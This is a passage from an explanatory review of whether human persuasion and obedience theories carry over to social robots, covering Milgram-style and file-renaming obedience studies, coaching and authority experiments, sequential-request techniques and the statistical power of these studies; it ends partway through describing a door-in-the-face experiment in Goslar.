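# Human Persuasion Theories in Human-Robot Interaction: Do They Transfer, and Why Do Studies Disagree?

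## What it means for a persuasion theory to transfer to a robot

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people deal with robots and how robots should behave around people. Part of the field concerns persuasion by social robots, which are physical robots that interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or other social signals. Designers have tried such robots as health coaches, learning aids and energy-saving advisers. Many researchers who test them borrow techniques from social psychology, where psychologists have studied how people influence one another since the early twentieth century.

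Theories of human persuasion have had uneven results when applied to robots. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people will sometimes go along with a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. Three later experiments replaced the group with robots. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) reports that the earliest found no significant effect. The other two, one with robots that acted in synchrony and one with a mixed group of robots and people, found that group pressure worked. Other techniques have also worked with one robot and had no effect with another. A theory of human persuasion transfers to robots if its findings about human persuaders also hold for robots. Whether they do depends partly on what "hold" means, which authors often leave undefined.

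### Persuasion, attitude change and compliance

Psychologists define persuasion in different ways. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines it as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, so a message that changes no one's attitude does not count. The handbook chapter *The Psychology of Attitudes and Persuasion* (2021) also counts failed attempts. In this literature, an attitude is a person's general evaluation of something, such as a candidate, a product, a policy or oneself. Robot researchers need a broader definition than either, because their robots often ask people to act rather than to change their opinions. Under that definition, persuasion is communication intended to change what another person believes, feels or does.

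Compliance is a narrower concept that refers to behaviour rather than opinion. It means doing what someone has asked when one could have refused. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, describe it as acquiescence to a request. The request can be implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without mentioning voting, as long as the target recognises that they are being urged to act.

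A persuasion attempt can change a person's attitude without gaining compliance, or the reverse. Someone may come to admire a charity but give nothing, or give money to get rid of the collector without thinking any better of the charity. The robot studies in the review by Liu and colleagues sometimes measured what participants did and sometimes how much they said the robot had persuaded them. Two experiments on the same technique can therefore disagree just because one measured actions and the other opinions.

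### Two accounts of human persuasion

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of attitude change in which "elaboration" means careful thought about the arguments in a message. In Petty and Cacioppo's example, a treasury secretary calls for a tax reform. One listener takes the central route, going to the library, consulting tax attorneys and reworking the household's taxes under the new rules. Another takes the peripheral route and favours the plan because the secretary seems credible. Which route people take depends on their motivation, such as whether the topic matters to them, and their ability, such as whether they know enough or are distracted. Attitudes formed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to counterarguments.

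The model was a response to conflicting findings much like those in robotics. Petty and Cacioppo report that by the 1970s, nearly every variable psychologists had studied increased persuasion in some situations, decreased it in others and had no effect in still others. Even expert speakers sometimes failed to persuade or reduced persuasion. The model partly explains this by proposing that one variable can serve as an argument, act as a superficial cue or change how hard people think. A robot's face might do any of these. So a robot that poses as an expert and fails to persuade does not necessarily differ from a human persuader, since human experts also fail under some conditions.

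Robert Cialdini's principles of influence concern compliance. *The Business of Influence*, by Rhoads and Cialdini, explains that he developed them by observing and taking part in the work of salespeople, fund raisers, advertisers and others who make a living by getting people to say yes. He reasoned that techniques that fail in those trades die out. He identified six principles: reciprocity (people return favours), consistency (they stick to earlier commitments), social validation (they do what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. His current list, in Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, adds a seventh, unity, or shared identity. Small expenses can have large effects. For example, a veterans' charity in the United States raised its donations from 18% to 35% by including address labels that cost a few cents in the envelope. Influence at Work presents the principles as shortcuts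 for overloaded people, which places them near the peripheral route.

### Why the theories might carry over, and why they might not

The main reason to expect transfer is the media equation, also called CASA ("computers are social actors"), the hypothesis that people apply the social rules they use with each other to machines, largely without thinking. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) summarised it as "media equal real life" and held that it applies to everyone and that thinking does not make it go away. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments that supported it, in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, were polite to them and returned their favours. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism, a real belief that the machine has human qualities, could not explain the results.

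If that is right, theories should transfer by default, and whatever works for a human persuader should work for a robot that gives off enough social signals. The difficulty is deciding what counts as enough. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, complain that the framework lacks explicit, testable propositions, so a failed experiment does little to refute it. They propose that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike or animal-like shape should each be sufficient to trigger a social response, while size, motion or a mechanical voice should not. They also allow for two mechanisms, a mindless one and a mindful one in which people knowingly treat the machine as humanlike. *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications)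 reports mixed findings from earlier attempts to identify which mechanism drives people's responses.

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, try to explain why people talk to robots as if they were persons while knowing that they are machines, which the media equation leaves unexplained. They argue that people see a robot as a depiction, as they do a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. A depiction has three layers. For Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, these are the raw machinery, the machinery seen as a figure of a humanlike being, and the character Asimo, whom people imagine as present and pretend to interact with. People can switch between these layers instantly.

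Clark and Fischer describe a robot named Smooth that offered water to three Danish adults. Beth answered its "Cheers!" with "Cheers" and lifted her glass, although the robot had no arms. A moment later she was talking about it in Danish to her companions, which would have been rude in front of a person. Arne went behind it to see what it was carrying, and Carl hung back. Three people are too few to show how often this happens, but Beth's sudden change is hard to explain if social responses are automatic. Clark and Fischer interpret an earlier study of 90 children and teenagers the same way. After 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie, 60% said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it. These answers are compatible if the participants took "Robovie" to mean the character in one question and the machine in the other.

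Clark and Fischer's view has consequences for persuasion, though they were not writing about it. A robot's request would come from a character, so somebody who won't go along with the pretence, as Carl wouldn't, has nobody to comply with. They also hold that people recognise authorities behind the robot: its designers, makers and owners. A person might then do what a robot asks out of respect for the hospital or laboratory that put it there. On this view, one should expect the same technique, used by the same robot, to work on some people and not on others. Several researchers who replied to the article rejected the view. Some held that people treat robots as real agents once they are dealing with them, others that robots form a category of their own, or that automatic processes matter more than the depiction view allows.

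### Same direction, same size, same mechanism

Claims of transfer come in three strengths, concerning the direction of an effect, its size, or its mechanism, and authors shift between them. Franklin and Ashton (2022) make all three in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics*, a short article on robots that adapt to their users. They say that the social factors at work between people "are also prominent in HRI", which means that the same factors influence people in the same direction. They also say that robot-delivered interactions "can be as effective as those delivered by humans", which is a claim about size, and they support it with one pilot trial. Their claim about mechanism is that the robot's physical body triggers the parts of human social cognition that are attuned to influence. All three claims could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

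The direction of an effect is the easiest to test. Researchers randomly assign people to a robot that uses the technique or to the same robot making the same request without it, and compare how many comply. They don't need a human persuader if the human finding is already well established.

A claim about size does need one, and ideally four groups: robot with the technique, robot without, human with, human without. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a technique lifts compliance from 20% to 40% for a robot and from 50% to 70% for a person. The technique adds 20 percentage points in both cases, although people obey the human more throughout. A team that ran only the two groups with the technique would see 40% against 70% and might conclude, wrongly, that the technique works badly for robots. (By ratio the robot comes out ahead, since its compliance doubles. Authors should say which scale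 they mean.)

A team also can't safely take its human baseline from an old publication. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey of Citibank branches in four countries, which asked employees about helping a coworker. Americans felt obliged to help if they owed the coworker a favour, while Spanish employees considered friendship and Germans considered the organisation's rules. An American result on reciprocity is therefore a doubtful baseline for a robot in Osaka or Eindhoven.

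Mechanism is the hardest part of transfer to establish, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1971 study by the psychologist Dennis Regan, a confederate gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the drink bought more. Participants without a drink bought more tickets if they liked the confederate more, but liking made no difference among those who had received one. This is good evidence that the drink worked through obligation rather than affection. An experiment in which people return a robot's favour would show that the effect has the same direction with robots. To show that the mechanism is also the same, researchers would have to find that even people who dislike the robot repay it, and rule out that participants were repaying the experimenter.

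Liu and colleagues describe a study in which a robot that showed goodwill encouraged participants, but the expected mechanism did not appear. Participants' ratings of the robot's credibility and likability did not correlate with their compliance, and one participant was "just not sure" that the robot was sincere.

A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of effect sizes that are plausible given a study's data. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Statistical power is the probability that a study of a given size will detect an effect that exists.

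Suppose a robot's technique raises compliance from 30% to 50%. An experiment with 25 people in each group has only about 30% power to detect this effect. Even if it observed exactly that 20-point gain, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −7 to +47 points, which would not rule out zero or an effect twice as large. Two teams that ran this experiment independently would disagree about whether the effect was significant about 42% of the time, even if their robots were identical. Reaching 80% power takes about 93 people per group. Estimating the difference between a robot's effect and a human's as precisely as the robot's effect alone takes about four times as many participants in total. If that difference is not significant, this does not show that the two effects are equal. To show that they are close enough to treat as equal, the interval around the difference has to be narrow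 enough to exclude any gap that would matter.

### The evidence up to 2019

The review by Liu and colleagues is the broadest survey of the early experiments. They searched three databases in August 2019, found 254 papers and, after screening, kept 54 that reported 60 studies. The earliest dated from 2005, and studies appeared steadily from 2008. The reviewers sorted the factors the experimenters had varied into five categories.

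| Category | What experimenters varied | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | A social robot against a pamphlet, a phone, a virtual agent or a person | Robots generally did better than pamphlets, phones and non-social robots; mixed results against virtual agents and people |
| Interaction | Speech, gaze, gesture | Robots with more cues persuaded more; gestures had only marginal effects |
| Social character | Sociability, gender, trustworthiness, how humanlike the robot's personality was | Sociable robots and robots that gave negative feedback gained more compliance; other traits gave inconsistent results |
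| Persuasive strategy | Techniques from human psychology, such as peer pressure, reciprocity and foot-in-the-door (a small request before a larger one) | Over half had marginal to significant positive effects; few replications |
| Context | Task difficulty, company, culture | People followed the robot's advice more on harder tasks; company and culture also made a difference |

Liu and colleagues judged the effects generally consistent for modality, interaction and context, and mixed for social character and persuasive strategy. This is discouraging for transfer, because the persuasive strategies come straight from human theories, while the consistent categories mostly concern practical questions, such as whether it helps to have a robot in the room or to let it speak.

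Findings on social character were inconsistent across studies. Experimenters expressed a humanlike personality in many different ways, with no consistent gain in persuasion, and one study found that it increased psychological reactance, the urge to resist when one feels one's freedom to choose is under threat. One experiment found that people responded better to a robot of the opposite gender, but another did not fully confirm this. Results for persuasive strategies were also mixed but more hopeful, since more than half of the strategies helped. However, that count includes marginal results, and counting successes and failures cannot distinguish a technique that does not work from an experiment too small to detect its effect. The reviewers attributed much of the conflict to the variety of tasks and measures, and to the many ways teams turned an abstract idea such as credibility into a robot's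 words, looks or movements.

They also concluded that robots can gain from human methods of persuasion, "but the effects are not the same as for human persuaders". This claim about the size of the effects rests on thin evidence, since the review cites only two studies that compare robots with human persuaders.

The settings were also narrow. Most of the experiments (87%) were live laboratory sessions, typically lasting half an hour to two hours, in which a hidden person controlled the robot, a method called Wizard of Oz. Nearly two thirds of the research used artificial tasks, such as a desert survival game or mixing a drink for an alien. Only two field studies followed people for longer, one for six weeks and the other for six months. Hardly any of this work could show whether a robot's influence lasts, which in the elaboration likelihood model separates thoughtful persuasion from the superficial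 kind.

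## Obedience to a robot in charge

Obedience is compliance with an order from someone in authority. The best-known evidence about it comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in the United States in the 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that he was studying how punishment affects learning. Each volunteer played the "teacher" and had to press a switch that supposedly gave an electric shock to a "learner" in another room whenever the learner made a mistake. The switches went up in steps of 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accomplice and received no shocks. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". In one version, 26 of the 40 volunteers went on to the highest shock, according to the British Psychological Society.

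Milgram ran more than twenty versions of his experiment, and obedience varied widely. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obedience meant going to the top of the shock scale and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed. Obedience depended partly on how directive and legitimate the experimenter was and how far away the experimenter sat. A robot experimenter may change several of these factors at once. Lower obedience to a robot is therefore not necessarily peculiar to robots, since a human experimenter with less legitimacy also got less obedience.

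Psychologists still disagree about why Milgram's volunteers obeyed, and their explanations lead to different expectations about robots. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reviews the main ones. Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they carry out someone else's will and do not feel fully responsible. If so, obedience to a robot depends largely on whether people can hand their responsibility to a machine. Other researchers think that volunteers obeyed mostly because they dreaded defying the experimenter to his face. An average of 55% went to the end in versions of the experiment where stopping required a direct clash, against 11% where it did not. If these researchers are right, people should obey robots less, because refusing a robot is less embarrassing. A third explanation is that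 volunteers identified with science and wanted to help it, in which case people might obey a robot in a university laboratory nearly as readily as a professor. Grzyb and Dolinski reject this explanation, partly because people in another recent experiment obeyed just as readily when they believed the study was a marketing test.

Ethics committees no longer approve the full procedure, so most researchers now use a shortened version that Jerry Burger published in 2009. This version, often called "obedience lite", stops at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In Grzyb and Dolinski's study, an actor of about 50 played the professor. He gave each participant a real 45-volt shock to show that the machine worked, and the learner's grunts turned into cries of pain as the voltage rose. The researchers left out the learner's final demand to be let go, told participants at least three times that they could leave,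 and had a clinical psychologist debrief them. Of the 40 people who did the standard version, 36 pressed all ten switches.

### Renaming files until told to stop

The first team to put a robot in the experimenter's role used a tedious task instead of electric shocks. Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, asked people to change the extensions of computer files from .jpg to .png by hand for up to 80 minutes. The cover story was that a machine-learning system needed the data. Team members James Young and Derek Cormier describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The team told participants twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave when they felt they had given enough data. Anyone who tried to leave met a series of prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that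 you continue". The series restarted with each new attempt, and the session ended early only if the participant resisted every prod in the series.

The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and Nao, a humanoid robot, for the others. Nao was 58 cm tall, had a childlike voice and sat on a desk. The team told participants that it had advanced artificial intelligence, but a hidden operator controlled it. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the team explaining that it told participants the robot needed "thinking time" to give the operator time to react. A light on the robot's chest blinked during these pauses.

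With the actor in charge, 86% of participants continued the task for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot in charge. Young and Cormier had expected people to ignore the robot, but participants argued with it and proposed compromises, and many then carried on. Some said afterwards that they had obeyed the robot even though they thought it might be broken.

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) sensibly limited their conclusion to the robot they tested, writing in the technical report *Placing robots in positions of authority* that people were less obedient "to our particular robot" than to a human. The same laboratory later tested other robots in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), which compared the human and the small humanoid with a disc-shaped Roomba and a computer server fitted with lights and sound. About half of participants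 obeyed a robot after saying that they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of whether participants thought it acted by itself, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority may matter more. The rates were 38% for the Roomba and 50% for the server, but the groups were too small to show that a robot's body is irrelevant.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the task in Poland with a human experimenter and Pepper, a larger humanoid robot on wheels. This time 75% obeyed the human and 63% obeyed the robot, a gap of 12 points in the same direction as the 40-point gap in Manitoba. Detecting a drop from 86% to 46% with 80% power takes about 21 people per group, while detecting a drop from 75% to 63% takes about 230, far more than most robot experiments have. In an ordinary laboratory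 sample, a gap of 12 points could easily have come out as zero or 25.

Maj and colleagues also measured how much work people did. SWPS University, where they carried out the study, reports that participants renamed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot, 37% fewer. The reported time per file was 23 seconds under the human and 82 under the robot. These times may be misleading, since 224 files at 82 seconds each would take about five hours. The 82 seconds is probably the mean of each participant's average, which a few very slow workers can raise considerably. The file count is more reliable, and the lower output under the robot suggests that an obedience rate can overstate a robot's influence, since people may stay at the task but do less.

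### How long people keep practising for a coach

A yes-or-no measure treats someone who gives up after 70 minutes the same as someone who gives up after five. Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured time instead. Their participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, and a coach called Alex gave feedback after each image. Participants could ask to move on to a test whenever they felt ready. The first four times they asked, the coach urged them to keep practising, in phrases modelled on Milgram's. The fourth time, the coach told them that their performance was sufficient but that it was "absolutely essential" to continue. The fifth request ended the session, and there was no test. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first request and the fifth.

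Participants saw invented scores that were always slightly above the pass mark, so they had good reason to think they were ready. Unlike the Manitoba robot, which had a hidden operator, these robots were programmed to react to the task.

The first study had 60 civilians, with 20 for each type of coach. The second had 91 cadets at the United States Air Force Academy. Haring and colleagues expected that military training might make people more obedient. They also added Baxter, an industrial humanoid about six feet tall, in case the other robots had been too small and cute to command respect.

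| Coach | Civilians: minutes of extra practice | Civilians: extra images | Cadets: minutes of extra practice | Cadets: extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 | 86 | 27.6 | 121 |
| Nao | 9.6 | 28 | 8.8 | 29 |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 | 32 | 11.4 | 42 |
| Baxter | not tested | not tested | 7.8 | 33 |

People practised 2.2 to 3.5 times as long for a human as for a robot, depending on the robot and the sample. The differences among the robots were not significant. A robot that scored 46 out of 100 for human likeness did not keep people practising longer than one that scored below 1, and the biggest robot had the lowest average time. The gap between human and robots was large compared with the variation between individuals (1.4 to 2.3 standard deviations), so groups of about 20 were enough to establish it. In the first study, participants with a coach in the room practised somewhat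 longer than those who saw one on live video, but the effect was borderline significant.

The cadets were no more obedient to robots than the civilians. They practised longer for the human coach, although Haring and colleagues did not test the two samples against each other. The human coach at the academy was a fourth-year cadet and most of the participants were in their first year, so she probably already had authority from the academy's hierarchy. Some of the cadet data had already appeared in a 2019 conference paper, so the two publications are not separate confirmations.

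The robots' prods still roughly doubled how long participants practised, from an average of about nine minutes when they first asked to stop. Participants also worked as carefully as before, detecting targets as accurately under a robot as under a human in both studies. The cadets spent longer on each image with Nao than with the human. This is the opposite of the Polish result, in which people slowed down under the robot. The tasks may explain the difference, because someone who wants to pass a test has a reason to look closely at radar images, while nobody has a reason of their own to rename files.

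Neither study can show how much of the extra practice was due to the coach. Haring and colleagues suggest adding a condition with no coach in future work. Some participants would no doubt have kept practising for a few minutes if the screen had just sent them back to the task. The file-renaming experiments have the same limitation because they compare one authority with another. They show which gets more obedience, but not how many people would have stayed for 80 minutes with no one urging them to.

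### Ninety per cent for the professor, ninety per cent for the robot

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) concluded that participants' reactions did not depend on whether a professor or a humanoid robot gave the instructions. They used the shortened shock procedure, with 20 people in each group. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, 18 people in each group pressed all ten switches. The two who refused the professor did so at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who refused the robot both did so at the eighth.

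The sample is too small for that conclusion. The observed difference is zero, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20 + 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 20), or about 0.095, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 percentage points either way. (This formula is crude with so few refusals. Newcombe's method, which handles small counts better, gives about 21 points.) The data are therefore compatible with only 71% of people obeying a robot when 90% obey a professor. They rule out a 40-point deficit like the one in Manitoba, at least for this task, but not the 12-point deficit that Maj and colleagues later found with file renaming.

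The study was also too small to detect anything but a large difference. Because 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would have given a significant result only if 11 or fewer of 20 had obeyed the robot. Narrowing the confidence interval for the difference to 10 percentage points either way would take about 70 people per group, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 280.

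More participants would help, but the procedure also has a ceiling effect. When nearly everyone obeys the professor, a more powerful authority can hardly score higher, and one with considerably less influence can still meet few refusals. Participants might feel quite different amounts of resistance to a professor and a robot, yet 18 could obey each, because the procedure stops at 150 volts, before the resistance would have led to refusal.

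Counting refusals may miss real differences in obedience. *Authority Knows No Gender* (Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero, 2025) tested 80 people with a short version of Milgram's procedure and found no difference between male and female experimenters. In another experiment, Grzyb and Doliński (2025) had half of the participants teach the learner his syllables for about eight minutes before testing him. In that group 9 of 40 refused, compared with 4 of 40 in the standard version, but the difference was not significant. The professor did have to use significantly more prods, or spoken instructions to continue, with those who had taught the learner (a median of 0.5, compared with 0 for the rest). In Milgram's own sessions, people who had needed prods earlier were the most likely to break off later. The number of prods would therefore be a better measure than the number of refusals for comparing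 a robot with a professor, and so would the time people hesitate before each switch.

Maj says that, to the team's knowledge, theirs is the first study to show that people will harm another person when a robot tells them to. The study's evidence for this obedience is much stronger than its evidence that people obey robots and humans equally. Eighteen of 20 people obeyed the robot, so even allowing for the small sample, at least about two thirds of similar people would obey it under the same laboratory conditions.

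### A robot that did better as a helper

All these experiments compared a human in authority with a robot in authority. In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat instead kept the robot the same and varied whether it had authority, which tests more directly whether authority makes a robot persuasive. They found that authority made the robot less persuasive.

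The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment by Saunderson and Nejat with 32 volunteers and a Pepper robot. Participants did difficult tests of attention and memory, such as recalling the items in a sequence, and Pepper tried to get them to change their answers to the ones it suggested. Saunderson and Nejat distinguish formal authority, which comes from a role such as boss or teacher, from real authority, which comes from control over decisions such as who gets money. To vary formal authority, they had Pepper act as the researcher for some participants, while for others Saunderson was the researcher and Pepper was a helper. To vary real authority, they had every participant do three tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with Pepper threatening to deduct money for wrong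 ones.

Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than as the researcher, and more persuasive with rewards than with penalties. Saunderson and Nejat explain the second result through prospect theory, according to which people prefer the safe option when they stand to gain and are more willing to gamble when they stand to lose. If participants saw the robot's suggestion as safer than their own estimate, they would follow it when offered a reward and rely on their own estimate when facing a penalty. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the rewards came before the penalties and tiredness or growing familiarity with the robot could have reduced its influence.

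They propose three explanations for the aversion to an authoritative robot. First, people may not see a robot's authority as legitimate. Saunderson points out that few people in North America have any relationship with robots or sense of shared identity with them. Second, participants may have perceived the robot's behaviour as dominant. Third, they may have felt that it threatened their autonomy, which would be a case of reactance. The aversion seemed to be stronger among men. Saunderson points to earlier studies in which men defied authority figures more often, and suggests that men may see such a robot as a threat to their status. The evidence for this difference is weak, because dividing 32 people by both role and sex leaves only about eight per group.

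The explanations make different predictions. If the obstacle is legitimacy, a hospital could reduce it by visibly appointing the robot to a job. If it is dominance, a softer manner should be enough, and the robot could keep its title. If people mind losing their freedom to choose, the robot should offer options. Saunderson and Nejat changed the role as a whole, so their data do not distinguish between these explanations. Participants' comments could also fit any of them; according to Cosmos' *Beware the robot bearing gifts*, people called the authoritative Pepper "inhuman" and "creepy". Some separate support for the legitimacy explanation comes from a study by Jois and Wagner. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that people in that study were less likely to comply with punishments that a robot administered,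 and might not accept that it had the authority to punish. That would also help to explain why penalties worked worse than rewards.

The aversion to a robot in charge was relative. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that by the end most people in the authority condition had still changed their answers as the robot suggested.

### Orders, advice and borrowed authority

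So far, Saunderson and Nejat's result does not conflict with the obedience experiments, in which robots in charge got 40% to 90% of people to do something unpleasant, because those experiments never included a robot without authority. A robot with authority might get 46% of people to go on renaming files, while a friendly one that asked for help might get 60%. Nobody has yet run that comparison with the file-renaming task.

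The two sets of experiments also measured different things, obedience in Manitoba and acceptance of advice in Toronto. The Manitoba participants wanted to leave, and the robot told them to continue. They could be sure that it was wrong about the value of another thousand files and still do as it said. The Toronto participants were unsure of an answer, and the robot offered one. They had reason to accept it only if the robot seemed likely to be right, and a title such as "researcher" gives little reason to think that a robot remembers a sequence better than anyone else. Because obedience and acceptance of advice can occur separately, a robot that is a good adviser to someone choosing between treatments may fail to clear a room during a fire, or the reverse.

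Participants may also have been obeying a person rather than the robot. IEEE Spectrum quotes the Manitoba researchers as saying that participants might be shifting the authority from the robot to a person. Haring and colleagues call the experimenter the "true" authority in their studies, because the experimenter introduced the coach and so lent it whatever authority it had. *Authoritative Robots* makes a similar point about the field in general, that people see such robots as authorities only if a human first introduces them as legitimate or if the robot is tied to a human authority figure, as with an android built to look like a famous professor. This is related to Clark and Fischer's idea, described in section 1, that people see the designers and owners behind a robot. If a participant in a Polish laboratory presses a switch because they assume the university approved the procedure, the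 robot is mostly relaying the university's authority, and one would expect people to obey it about as often as they obey a professor.

This could also explain part of the Toronto result. Participants dealt only with Pepper when it was the researcher, but a human researcher ran the session when it was the peer helper, so only the helper had a visible human authority behind it. Saunderson and Nejat attribute the difference to the robot's role, but participants may have trusted the helper partly because a scientist had evidently put it there to help.

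Haring and colleagues' results are harder to explain in this way. Their human and robot coaches both got their authority from the same experimenter, who introduced them and then left the room, yet people practised more than twice as long for the human. One plausible reason is that people feared a face-to-face clash with the human coach. Haring and colleagues mention that participants talked back to the robot, sometimes in strong language, which few would do to a stranger in the next chair. Another possible reason is how people judged the coaches' competence. Several participants complained that the coaches' feedback had not helped them, and Haring and colleagues suggest that people forgive this less readily in a machine, while ordinary politeness makes up for it with a human coach.

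Removing the researcher who introduces a robot is the cleanest way to separate the robot's own authority from its institution's. In one field experiment, a robot played the security guard at the exit of a public building on two Sunday afternoons and told people to use another door 30 metres away. The researchers recruited no one in advance, because a briefing might have transferred their own authority to the robot. About 60% of passers-by complied. Those who did tended to see the robot as more humanlike, although obeying it may have led them to see it that way. Complying required only a short walk, and there was no human guard for comparison. Even without an introduction from a researcher, people could reasonably assume that whoever ran the building had put the large robot in front of the door.

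## Requests made in sequence

A requester without authority can get someone to agree by making two requests in the right order. Psychologists have studied two such techniques. In foot-in-the-door, the requester starts with a small request that nearly everyone grants, then makes the larger one they actually want granted. In door-in-the-face, the requester starts with an extreme request that nearly everyone refuses, then retreats to the smaller one they actually want granted.

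Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser gave the classic demonstration of foot-in-the-door in 1966. They telephoned housewives in California with a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked the same women to let a team into their homes for two hours to go through the cupboards and list what was there. These women agreed about twice as often as women who heard only the second request. The usual explanation is that people try to act consistently with how they see themselves, and they infer what they are like partly from what they have done, which psychologists call self-perception. Someone who has helped once concludes that they are a helpful person and so helps again.

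Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the door-in-the-face technique in 1975. *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time?*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes one of their experiments, with 72 students at Arizona State University. When asked only to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours, 8 of 24 students agreed. Another 24 were first asked to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. All refused, and 13 then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini explains this by reciprocity. Dropping from two years to two hours looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return.

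Two further comparisons support that explanation. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* (Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment at the University of Cologne and again found that making the extreme request first raised acceptance of the smaller one. People who heard two similarly small requests agreed no more often than people who heard only one, so the gain did not come from being asked twice. The second comparison comes from Cialdini's own work, as recounted in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023). When a different person made the second request, 10.5% accepted, against 31.5% for the small request alone. The groups were too small for that drop to be significant, but there was no sign of the usual gain. If the technique worked only by making two hours look short next to two years, it should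 not matter who asks for the two hours.

After someone refuses a large request, reciprocity encourages them to accept a smaller one, but consistency encourages them to refuse again. The psychologists Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham showed the effect of consistency in *To comply or not comply* (1975), where they asked people to answer 30 survey questions. Of those who had first heard a small request, 51.9% agreed, compared with 33.3% of those who had heard no earlier request and 21.9% of those who had first heard a large one. The survey came from a different organisation than the first request, so nobody owed it a concession. Door-in-the-face presumably works only when people feel more obliged to return a concession than to stick to their refusal.

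Consistency depends on how people see themselves, so a robot might trigger it just by getting them to agree to a first request. Reciprocity requires people to feel that they owe the requester something. If they feel that they owe robots little, foot-in-the-door should transfer to robots, while door-in-the-face should fail or even backfire. At first sight, the best-known robot experiment on each technique fits this pattern.

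### A small yes to a machine

Austin Lee and Jake Liang, communication researchers at Chapman University, tested foot-in-the-door with a robot in 2019. According to Büttner and colleagues, they found a strong effect that did not depend on the robot's performance or its perceived credibility. Self-perception would predict this, because if participants agree to the second request because they agreed to the first, it should matter little how competent the robot seems. The evidence that credibility made no difference is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, though, because an experiment large enough to detect a strong effect can still miss a moderate influence on its strength.

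An experiment in an online virtual world suggests that the requester does matter. *To Be or Not to Be Human-Like in Virtual World* reports that an avatar made the target request directly to 200 people and made a smaller, preparatory request first to another 200. The avatar was a man, a woman, a flower, a balloon or a cube. Foot-in-the-door worked overall, but its success depended on the avatar having a human form. The researchers argue that a cube creates too little social presence (the sense of dealing with somebody) to trigger self-perception and commitment.

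The two results may be compatible. Lee and Liang looked at how credible the robot seemed, while the virtual-world experiment varied whether the requester resembled a person at all. A robot that talks may have enough social presence for the technique to work, and extra credibility may then add nothing. Testing this would require varying the humanlike features of actual robots. *(Un-)persuasive robots* (Boos, Schauer and colleagues, 2024) explores this question in three experiments on how humanlike cues affect foot-in-the-door.

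Such experiments need many participants because they compare the technique's effect with one kind of robot to its effect with another. If the technique works as well with a humanlike robot as it did in Snyder and Cunningham's study, it would raise agreement from 33% to 52%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 110 people per group. Showing that the rise disappears when the robot looks like a machine takes about 210 people in each of four groups. If the rise only halves, the experiment needs about 850 people in each group, or some 3,400 in total. A smaller study could easily reach the wrong conclusion about whether humanlike cues matter, even if the researchers made no mistakes.

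### Two years or two hours in Goslar

Büttner and colleagues ran what they believe was the first test of door-in-the-face with a robot. They set up a stand in a pedestrian zone in Goslar, Germany, with a poster inviting people to talk to a robot. Two experimenters told passers-by that they were from the university and wanted to test voice interaction. They took those who agreed to the robot and noted the answers from a distance. The robot, a ZoraBots humanoid called James, ran no AI and followed a script with set responses to "Ja" and "Nein".

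The 102 participants ranged from teenagers to people over 70. The robot made only the small request to 49 of them, chosen at random, asking them to help once at a two-hour event introducing international students to German culture. It first asked the other 53 to help at such an event every week for two years, and made the small request only if they refused.

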